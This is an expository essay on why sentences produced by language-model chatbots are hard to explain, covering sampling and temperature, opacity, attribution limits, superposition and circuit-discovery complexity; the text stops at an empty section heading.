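# Why chatbot sentences are hard to explain, and why users ask for reasons

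## How a chatbot produces a sentence, and what is meant by a black box

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. Today's widely used chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Users accept most of what chatbots write without comment, but occasionally a sentence surprises them. Suppose someone asks how to keep a loaf of bread fresh for two days, and the answer includes the sentence "Bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter." Refrigerators keep food fresh, so this looks like a mistake, and the user types "Why?" The question is hard to answer, partly because there is no readable account of how the network produced the sentence, and partly because "why" can mean more than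 one thing.

### From the message to the sentence

The model receives the user's question as part of one long run of text. The operator, meaning the company or developer that runs the chatbot, usually puts a system prompt before the question. This is a set of instructions that the user usually does not see. It might set a friendly tone, rule out medical advice or give today's date. The text also includes earlier turns of the conversation and sometimes documents that the operator's software has looked up.

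Software first cuts that text into tokens. Each token then becomes a list of numbers, called an embedding, and as the survey *Recent Advances in Neural Text Generation* (2022) describes it, the network passes these numbers forward layer by layer. A layer is a row of simple units, or neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers in the layer below. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write the calculation like this:

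$$a_j^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_i a_i^{(l)} w_{ij} + b_j\right)$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $b_j$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ is non-linear, meaning its graph is not a straight line; one common choice turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, adds an operation called attention, which uses the numbers at earlier places in the text to help compute those at the current place. It repeats these steps through dozens of layers, and this stacking of non-linear steps makes a result hard to trace back to its inputs.

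At the top, the network produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add to one. The temperature $T$ is a setting the operator or developer chooses, and is not part of the network.

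If the reply so far is "Bread goes stale faster in the" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, their logits might be 3, 2 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refrigerator | 3 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| open | 2 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| freezer | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, but it does change how likely each one is. "Freezer" has about one chance in 460 at the lowest of these temperatures and one in eight at the highest. According to *Text Generation*, a set of course slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), a temperature below 1 moves probability towards the frequent tokens and a temperature above 1 towards the rare ones, with a risk of repetitive text at the low end and incoherent text at the high end.

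The network's work on this token ends with the logits, and a separate procedure then chooses the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Pure sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Nucleus sampling does the same, but only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some total, say 90 per cent. In the bread example at $T = 1$, "refrigerator" and "open" together hold 96.5 per cent, so "freezer" is excluded and the other two are drawn with probabilities of roughly 73 and 27 per cent.

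The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, lecture slides for a course on artificial intelligence, illustrates the three procedures with continuations of "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding produces the statement that Paris is the capital of France, nucleus sampling produces praise for the architecture, and pure sampling produces "accordion Tuesday gravel". The example is exaggerated, but arithmetic shows the risk. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them absurd at any given point. If the absurd tokens together hold just 2 per cent of the probability at each step, pure sampling will pick at least one of them in a twenty-token sentence about a third of the time.

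Once the procedure has settled on a token, the software appends it to the text and runs the whole network again to get the next one. Stanford's lecture slides on language models reduce generation to this loop: compute the probability of the next token from everything before it, sample, and continue from the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. It stops when the draw lands on a special token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product,

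$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

with the prompt counted as part of what comes before. Nowhere in the procedure does anything output the sentence as a unit. If something in the layers anticipates later words, it can act only through the probabilities of the next token, one step at a time. And an early draw binds the later ones. Had "freezer" come up, the rest of the sentence would have been built around "freezer", and the user would have read a false claim (deep freezing nearly halts staling) from the same weights and the same question.

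The weights come from two stages of training. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and after each round of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), another set of lecture slides, contrasts this with older n-gram models, which also assign probabilities and sample from them but are trained by counting. A simple n-gram model's probabilities are easier to explain, because the probability of "refrigerator" after "in the" is one count divided by another, and a user could look up both. In a neural network, what was learned from any one passage is spread across the weights and mixed with what was learned from the rest of the text.

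A model learns grammar, facts and many phrases in pre-training, but at that point it may well continue a question about bread with more questions about bread instead of an answer. Post-training makes it a chatbot. Developers train the model further on chosen examples of good replies and reward replies that people or automatic graders rate highly. Its habit of answering, its tone and its refusals come mostly from this stage. No one writes a rule about bread and refrigerators at either stage.

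### Three senses of "black box"

Engineers call a system a black box when an observer can see its inputs and outputs but can't see or understand what happens between them. People often call chatbots black boxes, but they mean different things by it. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The article is about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and search engines, but the three sources also fit the bread sentence well.

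One reason a chatbot may be a black box is secrecy, which disclosure would fix. A company may withhold the weights, the system prompt, the temperature and the probabilities of the tokens that were not selected. The user then has only a record of messages and replies, which many different mechanisms could have produced.

A system can also be a black box to people who lack the training to understand it. Someone who doesn't know what a logit is learns nothing from a file full of them, just as a patient may learn nothing from a sheet of blood values. The remedy is teaching, or an explanation from someone with the right background.

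The last source of opacity remains when the other two are gone, and neither disclosure nor teaching removes it. An expert with every weight, setting and intermediate number can rerun the bread reply and confirm each multiplication. The result is a complete record of the calculation, but not a reason that a person could follow, because it consists of billions of small operations and no single one of them is about bread. Burrell traces this kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

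A model can be hard to interpret even when its weights are public. Meta, the company behind Facebook, released the weights of its model Llama 3 70B (the number stands for 70 billion weights), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and inspect every number in it. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), who specialise in language technology, ran it on their own machines for *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*. Neither secrecy nor lack of training stood in their way, yet their comparison of three text generators marks Llama as not interpretable, along with BART, a smaller neural model that is also open. These ratings are the researchers' judgement and not the outcome of a test, but the judgement is usual in the field. Researchers can take measurements on published weights, but they cannot read them like a text.

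A standard textbook offers a small sign of the same imbalance, that methods for building language models are settled enough to teach from end to end while methods for interpreting them are not yet. The August 2026 release of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has a full chapter on transformers, pre-training and decoding. Its chapter on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, is described in the book as a stub, about half finished.

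*WT5?!* (2020), a paper on training models to explain their outputs in words, argues that humans are black boxes too, because they cannot get a full and transparent view of their own decision-making. It concludes that networks should learn to give reasons in plain text, as people do. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it changes the standard for an explanation, since a reason that would satisfy us in conversation need not describe the mechanism behind a person's or a network's decision. Whether a chatbot's reasons deserve the credit we give to people's reasons is a separate question.

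### The "nested non-linear structure"

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that deep networks usually work as black boxes "because of their nested non-linear structure". "Nested" means that each layer's function takes the previous layer's output as its input.

Researchers in the same circle had used similar wording earlier. In 2015 Samek and colleagues blamed a "multi-layer nonlinear structure", and later that year *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) used nearly the same words. Both papers were about image classification. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) repeated the 2017 phrase almost unchanged.

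None of this work was done with chatbots in mind. The 2017 paper does open with an output that was not a label, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that an expert said he had never seen a human play. But the paper tests its explanation methods on three labelling tasks: naming the object in a photograph, sorting newsgroup posts by topic, and recognising an action in a video. For one post that the network had filed under medicine, the methods picked out words such as "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". The methods explained a single score for a single label, whereas a chatbot's reply of forty tokens involves forty sets of probabilities and forty picks, each depending on the ones before.

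Samek and Müller wrote in 2019 that when a translation service produces ungrammatical output, the consequences are "rather unspectacular", so the need for transparency is low. That was reasonable in comparison with medicine and self-driving cars, but the argument is weaker now that people ask chatbots medical questions. A language model is also a deep network, so the term "black box" applies to it too, but explanation methods designed for labels do not necessarily work for sentences.

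### Generators whose choices people could read

Machine-written text can be easy to explain. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes one of the first programs to hold a typed conversation. The program searched the user's message for keywords. A keyword triggered a rule that took the sentence apart, and a second rule reassembled the pieces into a reply. The rules were in a script that people could open and edit, so a user puzzled by a reply could have learned in a minute exactly which keyword and rules produced it. Weizenbaum thought clever programs usually lost their mystery once someone explained their workings in plain language. The "magic crumbles away," he wrote, and a collection of comprehensible procedures remains.

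Later systems that turned data into text kept this property while doing more. Miró Maestre, Martínez-Murillo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe the classic design as a pipeline of three stages: deciding what to include, deciding how to put it, and producing the final wording. Rules or decision trees guided each stage, so when a phrase was odd, one could ask whether the system had picked the wrong fact or worded the right one badly. Neural generators combined the stages into one. *A Text Reassembling Approach to Natural Language Generation* (2020) cautions that people could read the old systems' rules only "to varying extents", and criticizes the new systems because their logic is hidden behind large matrices.

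Warczyński and colleagues recently built a system whose rules people can read. They had Llama write short Python rules for turning facts into sentences, then ran the rules without Llama. The median rule is five lines long and the longest is 51. Their example turns two facts, that Mozart's birthplace is Vienna and that his birth year is 1756, into the sentence "Mozart was born in 1756 in Vienna." Mozart was actually born in Salzburg, and a reader who notices the error can trace "Vienna" back through a rule to the input that contained it. The researchers also asked an experienced programmer to repair five faulty outputs. Each repair took three minutes on average, and the automatic quality scores did not drop.

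The program handles only the kinds of fact it has rules for, and a single dataset yielded 3,408 rules. The researchers then generated about 110,000 more for combinations of facts that the training data might lack, but these barely changed the quality scores. The program is readable, but it was not the most accurate system tested. In a check of 75 examples, about 13 per cent of its outputs contained facts that the data did not support, compared with 7 per cent for Llama prompted directly and 33 per cent for BART. Anyone can see which rule produced a sentence, but explaining the rule's wording would require explaining Llama, which is itself a black box.

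### Two things that "why" can ask for

An explanation is an answer to a why-question. Samek and colleagues (2015) ask what made a trained neural network give its response to one particular input. They distinguish this from asking which features matter on average across the training data. The user with the loaf is likewise asking about one particular sentence. But "Why?" after a sentence can be read in two ways, and an answer to one reading can be useless for the other.

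A causal explanation is an account of what made the system produce the sentence. For the bread sentence, it would refer to the model's input text, the weights and the draw. Perhaps articles about storing bread were common in the pre-training text and made "refrigerator" likely after those words, or perhaps the system prompt included a request for surprising tips. Samek and Müller mean this kind of explanation when they write of explaining a prediction as it is, even if it is incorrect.

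A justification explains why what a sentence says is true or appropriate. The justification for the bread sentence comes from food chemistry. As a loaf ages, its starch recrystallises and the crumb turns firm, and this happens faster in a refrigerator than at room temperature, so the sentence is true even though it looked odd. A baker could give this justification without knowing that the chatbot exists.

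We can have a causal explanation for a sentence without a justification, or the reverse. The Mozart sentence can be explained causally down to the line of code, but it has no justification because it is false. The bread sentence has a sound justification, but users cannot find out what caused it, and developers cannot find out in any detail. The chemistry may have played some part in producing the sentence, or the network may have reproduced common kitchen advice without using anything about starch. The justification is equally good in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell which one happened.

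If the user types "Why?", the chatbot will very probably reply with an explanation about starch. It generates this reply token by token, in the same loop that produced the earlier sentence, which is now part of the model's input. The reply may be correct about bread, but the user may mistake it for an explanation of how the chatbot produced the earlier sentence.

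## Why stacked non-linear layers resist explanation

A causal explanation of the bread sentence would have to come from the network's calculation. The phrase "nested non-linear structure" is shorthand for a five-step argument that finding such an explanation is hard. Inputs interact, so no single input has a fixed effect. Layers multiply the interactions. Most concepts have no neuron of their own. When someone removes a part of the network, other parts can make up for it. Each token the chatbot writes becomes input for the next. All five steps hold for today's language models, at least to a degree, but each faces a serious objection.

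### What one input contributes

A shop bill is linear. Each item adds its price times its quantity, whatever else is in the basket. A linear model works in the same way:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

The first input contributes $w_1 x_1$ whatever the second one is, so anyone who knows the weights can explain the output.

In a non-linear model, what one input contributes depends on the others. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 when the user asks about storing bread and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 when the system prompt asks for surprising tips. An output of 1 means that the chatbot gives the tip about the refrigerator. Two very small networks could connect them:

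$$A = \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) \qquad B = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

Relu is the usual name for the non-linear function that turns negative numbers into zero. Gate B is no more complicated than gate A, because it equals $1 - \text{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. When both inputs are 1, both gates output 1, but gate A needs both inputs to be 1, while gate B needs only one. The user would want to know which gate is at work. Under gate A the tip would disappear if the operator deleted its request for surprises, and under gate B it would stay.

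An obvious test is to remove one input and see how far the output falls. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) call this occlusion analysis in *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*. Gate A's output falls from 1 to 0 when either input is removed, so each input scores 1. Gate B's output stays at 1, so each input scores 0, which taken literally means that neither caused the output. The scores add up to 2 for gate A and 0 for gate B, although both gates output 1 before an input was removed.

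Shapley values avoid that result. They come from a theory by the economist Lloyd Shapley about how partners should divide what they earn together. The method adds the inputs one by one, in every possible order, and gives each input the average of the changes it makes. With two inputs there are only two orders:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\right]$$

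For gate A, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 1. For gate B, the first is 1 and the second is 0. The average is 0.5 for both gates, and the second input also gets 0.5.

| Method | Gate A (both needed) | Gate B (either enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient (slope at the present input) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients (slope averaged on the way from 0,0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

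No method in the table contains a mistake. Removal measures whether the output would have changed without an input, and Shapley values divide credit for the output among the inputs. But any method that divides an output of 1 between two identical inputs, and treats them identically, has to give each 0.5, so it can't distinguish cases where both inputs are needed from cases where either is enough.

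An explanation could also report the interaction between the inputs. The quantity $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$ is 1 for gate A and −1 for gate B, so it distinguishes them. This works for two inputs, but a full account needs a term for every combination of inputs, which makes 3 terms for two inputs and more than a million for twenty. A chatbot's input often runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Most of the terms are presumably close to zero, but someone has to find out which ones.

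### What depth adds

Depth alone doesn't make a network hard to explain. Two linear layers in a row multiply the input by one table of weights and then by another, which gives the same result as a single layer that uses the product of the two tables. A hundred linear layers could be reduced to one in the same way, but a non-linear step between layers prevents this.

Although a relu network is non-linear overall, its graph consists of flat pieces, so close enough to a given input we could treat it as a linear model and read off the contributions. Samek and colleagues did this with a two-layer network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample with a low predicted strength, the method gave an explanation that an engineer can understand: too little cement and a below-average age, partly offset by a large amount of blast furnace slag.

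How useful such an explanation is depends on the size of the pieces, and depth can make them very small. Take a layer of two neurons that computes

$$g(x) = 2\,\text{relu}(x) - 4\,\text{relu}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If a second copy of the layer takes that output as its input, the result rises and falls twice. Ten layers, with twenty neurons in total, produce 1,024 straight pieces that alternately rise and fall. Shifting $x$ by one thousandth is enough to change whether a further small increase raises or lowers the output. A single layer would need more than a thousand neurons to produce that many pieces.

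This network was designed to be a difficult case, and trained networks may not be as bad. But Samek and colleagues describe a similar effect in VGG-16, a well-known image-recognition network. When researchers fed it successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of its "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself, so an explanation based on the gradient would have varied erratically from frame to frame. Averaging the gradient over many slightly altered inputs reduces this noise, but the result then describes a range of similar inputs rather than the one the user asked about.

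It is also hard to choose what to compare an input with. An input's contribution is always a difference from some reference in which that input is missing. In a large image, a reference can look the same to us yet give a completely different output, because tens of thousands of tiny changes add up. In text, deleting "bread" from the user's question leaves a broken sentence, and replacing it with "fish" makes a different question.

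### What scores cannot settle

An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these scores can fail at the fairly modest task of predicting, from the attribution for one example, whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if one input changed a little.

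The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if each input gets the score it would get alone in a model where inputs do not interact. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the popular software version of Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

The proof makes two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around its present value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range that interests the user. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the example with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Then every test that uses only the scores obeys

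$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Both are for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

An input can have the same attribution score in two models that respond to it differently. Suppose each model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the present input of 1. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, so the input scores 1 in both models, whatever the output does in between. One model's output might rise in a straight line, while the other's might climb to 1.1 before the input reaches 1 and be falling when it gets there. To get a higher output, a user would need to raise the input in the first model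 but lower it slightly in the second.

A theorem about the worst-case model might not matter much in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

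None of these tests used text. The researchers expect the proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which excludes a word that is either present or absent. The two gates show that scores can mislead in that case too. The positive results are at least as important for chatbots. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and running the model repeatedly with altered inputs works for larger ones. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs gave a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting that the inputs mattered, with no false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then choosing a method that answers it.

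*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair in order. For example, one of two equally accurate models might rely on the word "loaf" in a question and the other on the word "bread". A faithful ranking would put "loaf" first for one model and "bread" first for the other, so it would not be stable. Ranking the words as tied would be stable but incomplete. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a computer-checked version. The result matters more to a company that retrains its chatbot and wants its earlier explanations to still apply than to a user with a question about one fixed model.

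### Concepts without neurons of their own

Looking for concepts inside the network, rather than studying its inputs, is also difficult because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and most concepts involve many neurons. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and it lets a layer hold more concepts than it has neurons. If one neuron stood for "refrigerator", its output would show whether the network was using that concept, but only a few neurons behave even roughly like this.

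A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own pair of outputs: (1, 0) for "bread", (−0.5, 0.87) for "refrigerator" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "France". To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the actual outputs by that concept's pair and adds the two products. If only "bread" is present, the check for "bread" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which relu turns into zero, so the later layer correctly detects only "bread". But someone who sees only the first neuron's output of −0.5 cannot tell whether the text is about refrigerators or France. And if all three concepts are present at full strength, their pairs add up to (0, 0). The arrangement works because any one passage involves only a few of the concepts a network has learned.

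The best objection, which the example also supports, is that the neuron may be the wrong unit to study. Anyone who knows the three pairs can recover the concepts as easily as the later layer does. Researchers have developed methods that search for the right patterns, and this is a promising approach. But they don't start with a list of the concepts or their patterns, and a large model may have an enormous number of both.

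The choice of unit also affects what researchers find. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that together produce some behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that this search usually assumes each of the smallest parts does only one thing, which superposition contradicts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The same large components recur across examples of a task, but much the same ones turn up for unrelated tasks, so they don't explain what is special about a task. Single neurons differ between tasks, but they also differ between examples of the same task, so they don't describe the task in general.

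### When other parts make up for a missing one

Biologists often find out what a gene or a brain region does by disabling it, and researchers do the same with parts of a neural network. The test fails when another part compensates for the disabled one. Suppose one part outputs $P = 1$, another outputs $Q = \text{relu}(1 - P)$, and the network adds them up. In the intact network $Q$ is 0, so the whole total comes from $P$. If we set $P$ to 0, $Q$ rises to 1 and the total stays the same, so the test gives $P$ a score of zero.

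The test can also err in the other direction. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network with two inputs and six parts. The network combines its parts with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1.

| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | always 0 |

The duplicates cancel, and the whole network outputs $x_2$. The parts $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ can produce this output without the rest of the network. The part $v_1$ can also do it alone, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ only cancel each other. But removing just one of the three parts ruins the result, so all three look essential if we test them one at a time.

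An experimenter can avoid both errors by removing parts in groups. Removing $P$ and $Q$ together brings the total to 0, which reveals the standby. But there can be too many groups to test. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by today's standards, has 144 attention heads, the units that carry out the attention operation. Fourteen heads can form 16,384 groups, and researchers have tested all of them. For all 144 heads, the number of groups has 44 digits.

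### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if a search finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, other circuits may reproduce it too. In the toy network, $v_1$ alone outputs $x_2$, and so do $v_2$ and $v_4$ together. By a simple count, 16 of the 64 possible subsets of the six parts give the right output for every input. Testing only the output gives us no reason to prefer one of the 16 over the others.

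*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers took trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits passed the field's usual tests at the same time, and so did several interpretations of what the parts were doing. Because the search was exhaustive, a poor search method can't account for the result. However, these were toy networks, and nobody can list every candidate explanation for a chatbot.

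However, the same 2026 paper also notes that circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation. In the toy network, the circuit of $v_3$ and $v_5$ duplicates the circuit of $v_2$ and $v_4$, so an explanation could use either. The circuit consisting of $v_1$ alone is not a duplicate, because it reads $x_2$ directly and never uses $x_1$. Having many circuits is a problem only where they would lead to different explanations.

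He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when an experiment can settle a claim about how a network computes. Take the real mechanism, and compare it with the mechanism that is hardest to tell apart from it among all those that would make the claim false. The information distance $D^*$ is the average amount of evidence that one trial of a well-designed experiment provides against that rival. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can settle the claim. If it is larger than zero, a test with error probability $\alpha$ needs on average at least

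$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 0.01 units of evidence per trial, that makes about 300.

In one demonstration, two small networks have exactly the same input-output behaviour, but one has feedback loops and the other passes signals only forwards. An experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs can never find out which network they are testing, and a user who has only the chat window is in the same position. If the experimenter also records a single internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to identify the network with odds of 20 to 1.

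He and colleagues also compared thirty networks that had learned to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, all with 100 per cent accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers then audited seven chat-style language models with up to 7.6 billion weights and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, typically about how many attention heads were enough to carry an answer. These results fall far short of fully explaining a reply, but they show that someone with access to a model's internals can establish some facts about its mechanism with a known error rate.

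### The cost of the search

Even when a suitable circuit exists, finding it can take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that one version of the search is NP-complete. In this version, the task is to find a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same output as the whole network for one given input. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult.

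The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. The result for shallow networks counts against the simplest version of the argument from depth, because it suggests that the difficulty comes from the many ways neurons can combine, and that depth is only one source of it.

The results apply to multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of neurons without attention. Transformers contain such stacks, so the results are relevant to any search for circuits among a transformer's neurons. However, the results describe the worst case. An NP-complete problem can still be easy for the examples that come up in practice, and trained networks might have a structure that helps the search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

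Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems that are still useful. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. With all the neurons the output is right, and we can assume that with none of them it is wrong. If we add the neurons one at a time, at some point adding a neuron must change the output from wrong to right. We can find such a neuron by repeatedly halving the range we search, which takes about ten checks for a thousand neurons. The resulting circuit may include many neurons that do nothing, but it is correct for the input in question, and we know one neuron it needs. They suggest that popular search methods often get interesting results because they solve this easier problem, and that the methods disappoint when researchers expect the smallest circuit or one that works for every input.

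Hadad and colleagues have since made circuits more trustworthy. Their algorithms use software to prove that a circuit agrees with the network across a continuous range of inputs, whereas earlier methods tested only a sample. In their experiments, tiny changes to the input made a circuit found by sampling disagree with the network. But the experiments used standard image networks from verification research, and each proof takes a lot of computing.

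### From one number to a sentence

So far we have tried to explain one output, but a sentence is a chain of them. If we treat each word of the bread sentence as one token, "refrigerator" is the seventh. The user's question affected it directly and also through the six words before it, each of which influenced the words that followed. That makes 64 routes from the question to "refrigerator", including the direct one, because a route can pass through any combination of those six words. The fortieth token of a reply has about 550 billion routes leading to it, although most of them will carry hardly any influence.

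An explanation of the wrong step is not much use. The bread sentence is odd because it combines "faster" with "refrigerator". Once the reply contained "Bread goes stale faster in the", the word "refrigerator" was a likely continuation. An attribution for that word might give high scores to "stale" and "faster", which would be accurate but would not help the user. The puzzling step came three words earlier, when the software produced "faster" but could have produced "slower". Because the software draws tokens at random, "faster" may have come up partly by chance.

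The best objection to this part of the argument is that everything one step of the chain passes on to the next is in the text or can be recomputed from it. So we can stop at any word, look at the probabilities there, change an earlier word and run the model again. The chain makes an explanation longer, but it doesn't add a new kind of obscurity. It does make replies harder to compare, because a reply that continues from "slower" soon has different words in every position.

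Circuit studies usually avoid this problem by explaining a single next token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions an older approach to sequences. In the 1990s, researchers sorted the internal states of small recurrent networks, which read a sentence one symbol at a time, into a limited number of groups. They could then describe a network's processing as a series of moves between groups. A chatbot has so many possible internal states that a faithful description of this kind would probably be as hard to read as the network itself.

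### Known weights and opaque brains

A network can be hard to explain even when nothing about it is secret. The developers have every weight, and the arithmetic is exact. Chess players can also see the whole board, and the rules fit on a page, yet the best move can be very hard to find. Finding a small circuit in a network is hard in the same way, even though the complete network is given as part of the problem.

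We lack a description at a level between the single multiplication and the finished sentence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this a "significant explanatory gap" between low-level mechanisms and abstract descriptions of behaviour. It adds that mathematical theories of causality could in principle provide a framework, but are hard to apply directly to the low-level workings of a network.

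Still, the critic has a point about particular questions. In the ten-layer network with 1,024 pieces, a minute of arithmetic shows whether the output rises or falls at a given input, although a general description of the network is long. Similarly, because a chatbot's developers know its weights, they can run the model without the request for surprising tips and see what the probabilities would have been.

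*WT5?!* draws a comparison with people, whose brains are also opaque but who give reasons all the time. The claim that brains are opaque is well supported. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) shows that finding the smallest circuit of a certain kind in an abstract model of a nervous system is at least as hard as a class of problems thought to be harder than the NP-complete ones, even if an approximate answer will do. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, likewise argue that understanding such circuits would remain intractable even if researchers removed many other obstacles. According to Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability face the same bottlenecks in inferring mechanisms from observations.

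So people can give reasons even when the mechanism behind their behavior is opaque, though those reasons may leave the mechanism out. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* remarks that a doctor's explanation of a treatment helps the patient trust the doctor, and that someone who never reveals any intentions comes across as a "strange fellow". We can also use a doctor's reason to predict something about how the doctor will treat the next patient, and we can hold the doctor to it. We need experiments to find out whether a chatbot's statements about itself are similarly connected to what it does, because the comparison with brains cannot settle this.

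### Hard or impossible

Researchers have explained how neural networks perform some narrow tasks, so stacked non-linear layers do not make explanation impossible in general. One example in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) is the work of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern. If "Mary Smith" occurred earlier in the text and "Mary" comes up again, they raise the probability of "Smith". Another example is the completion of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some parts of the network detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress that name, and others copy "Mary" to the output. The review concludes that networks are "not arbitrary black boxes".

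A general impossibility would also be hard to prove, because it isn't clear what would be impossible. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability still lacks a shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Existing proofs are narrower. Under the assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues, no complete and linear set of scores can guarantee an answer to every question about how a model would react to a change. Without looking inside a model, nobody can distinguish between mechanisms that behave identically. And if NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method will find a small circuit in every network.

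A chatbot's sentence is hard to explain, and how hard depends on the question and on who is asking. Someone who can run the model with and without a line of the system prompt can measure how much that line raised the probability of the bread sentence. A user in the chat window can't make this comparison properly, because they can't see the system prompt or the probabilities. No one, including the developers, can currently give a readable account of everything in the network that led to the sentence.

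## What makes a generated sentence strange, and where its cause can lie

Nobody can trace a strange sentence through every step of the network, but people can often tell roughly where the strangeness came from. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies blamed odd replies on an edited system prompt, a reward used in training, and software that made arithmetic errors. These faults need different fixes, and a user who sees only the reply can't easily tell them apart.

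### What counts as strange

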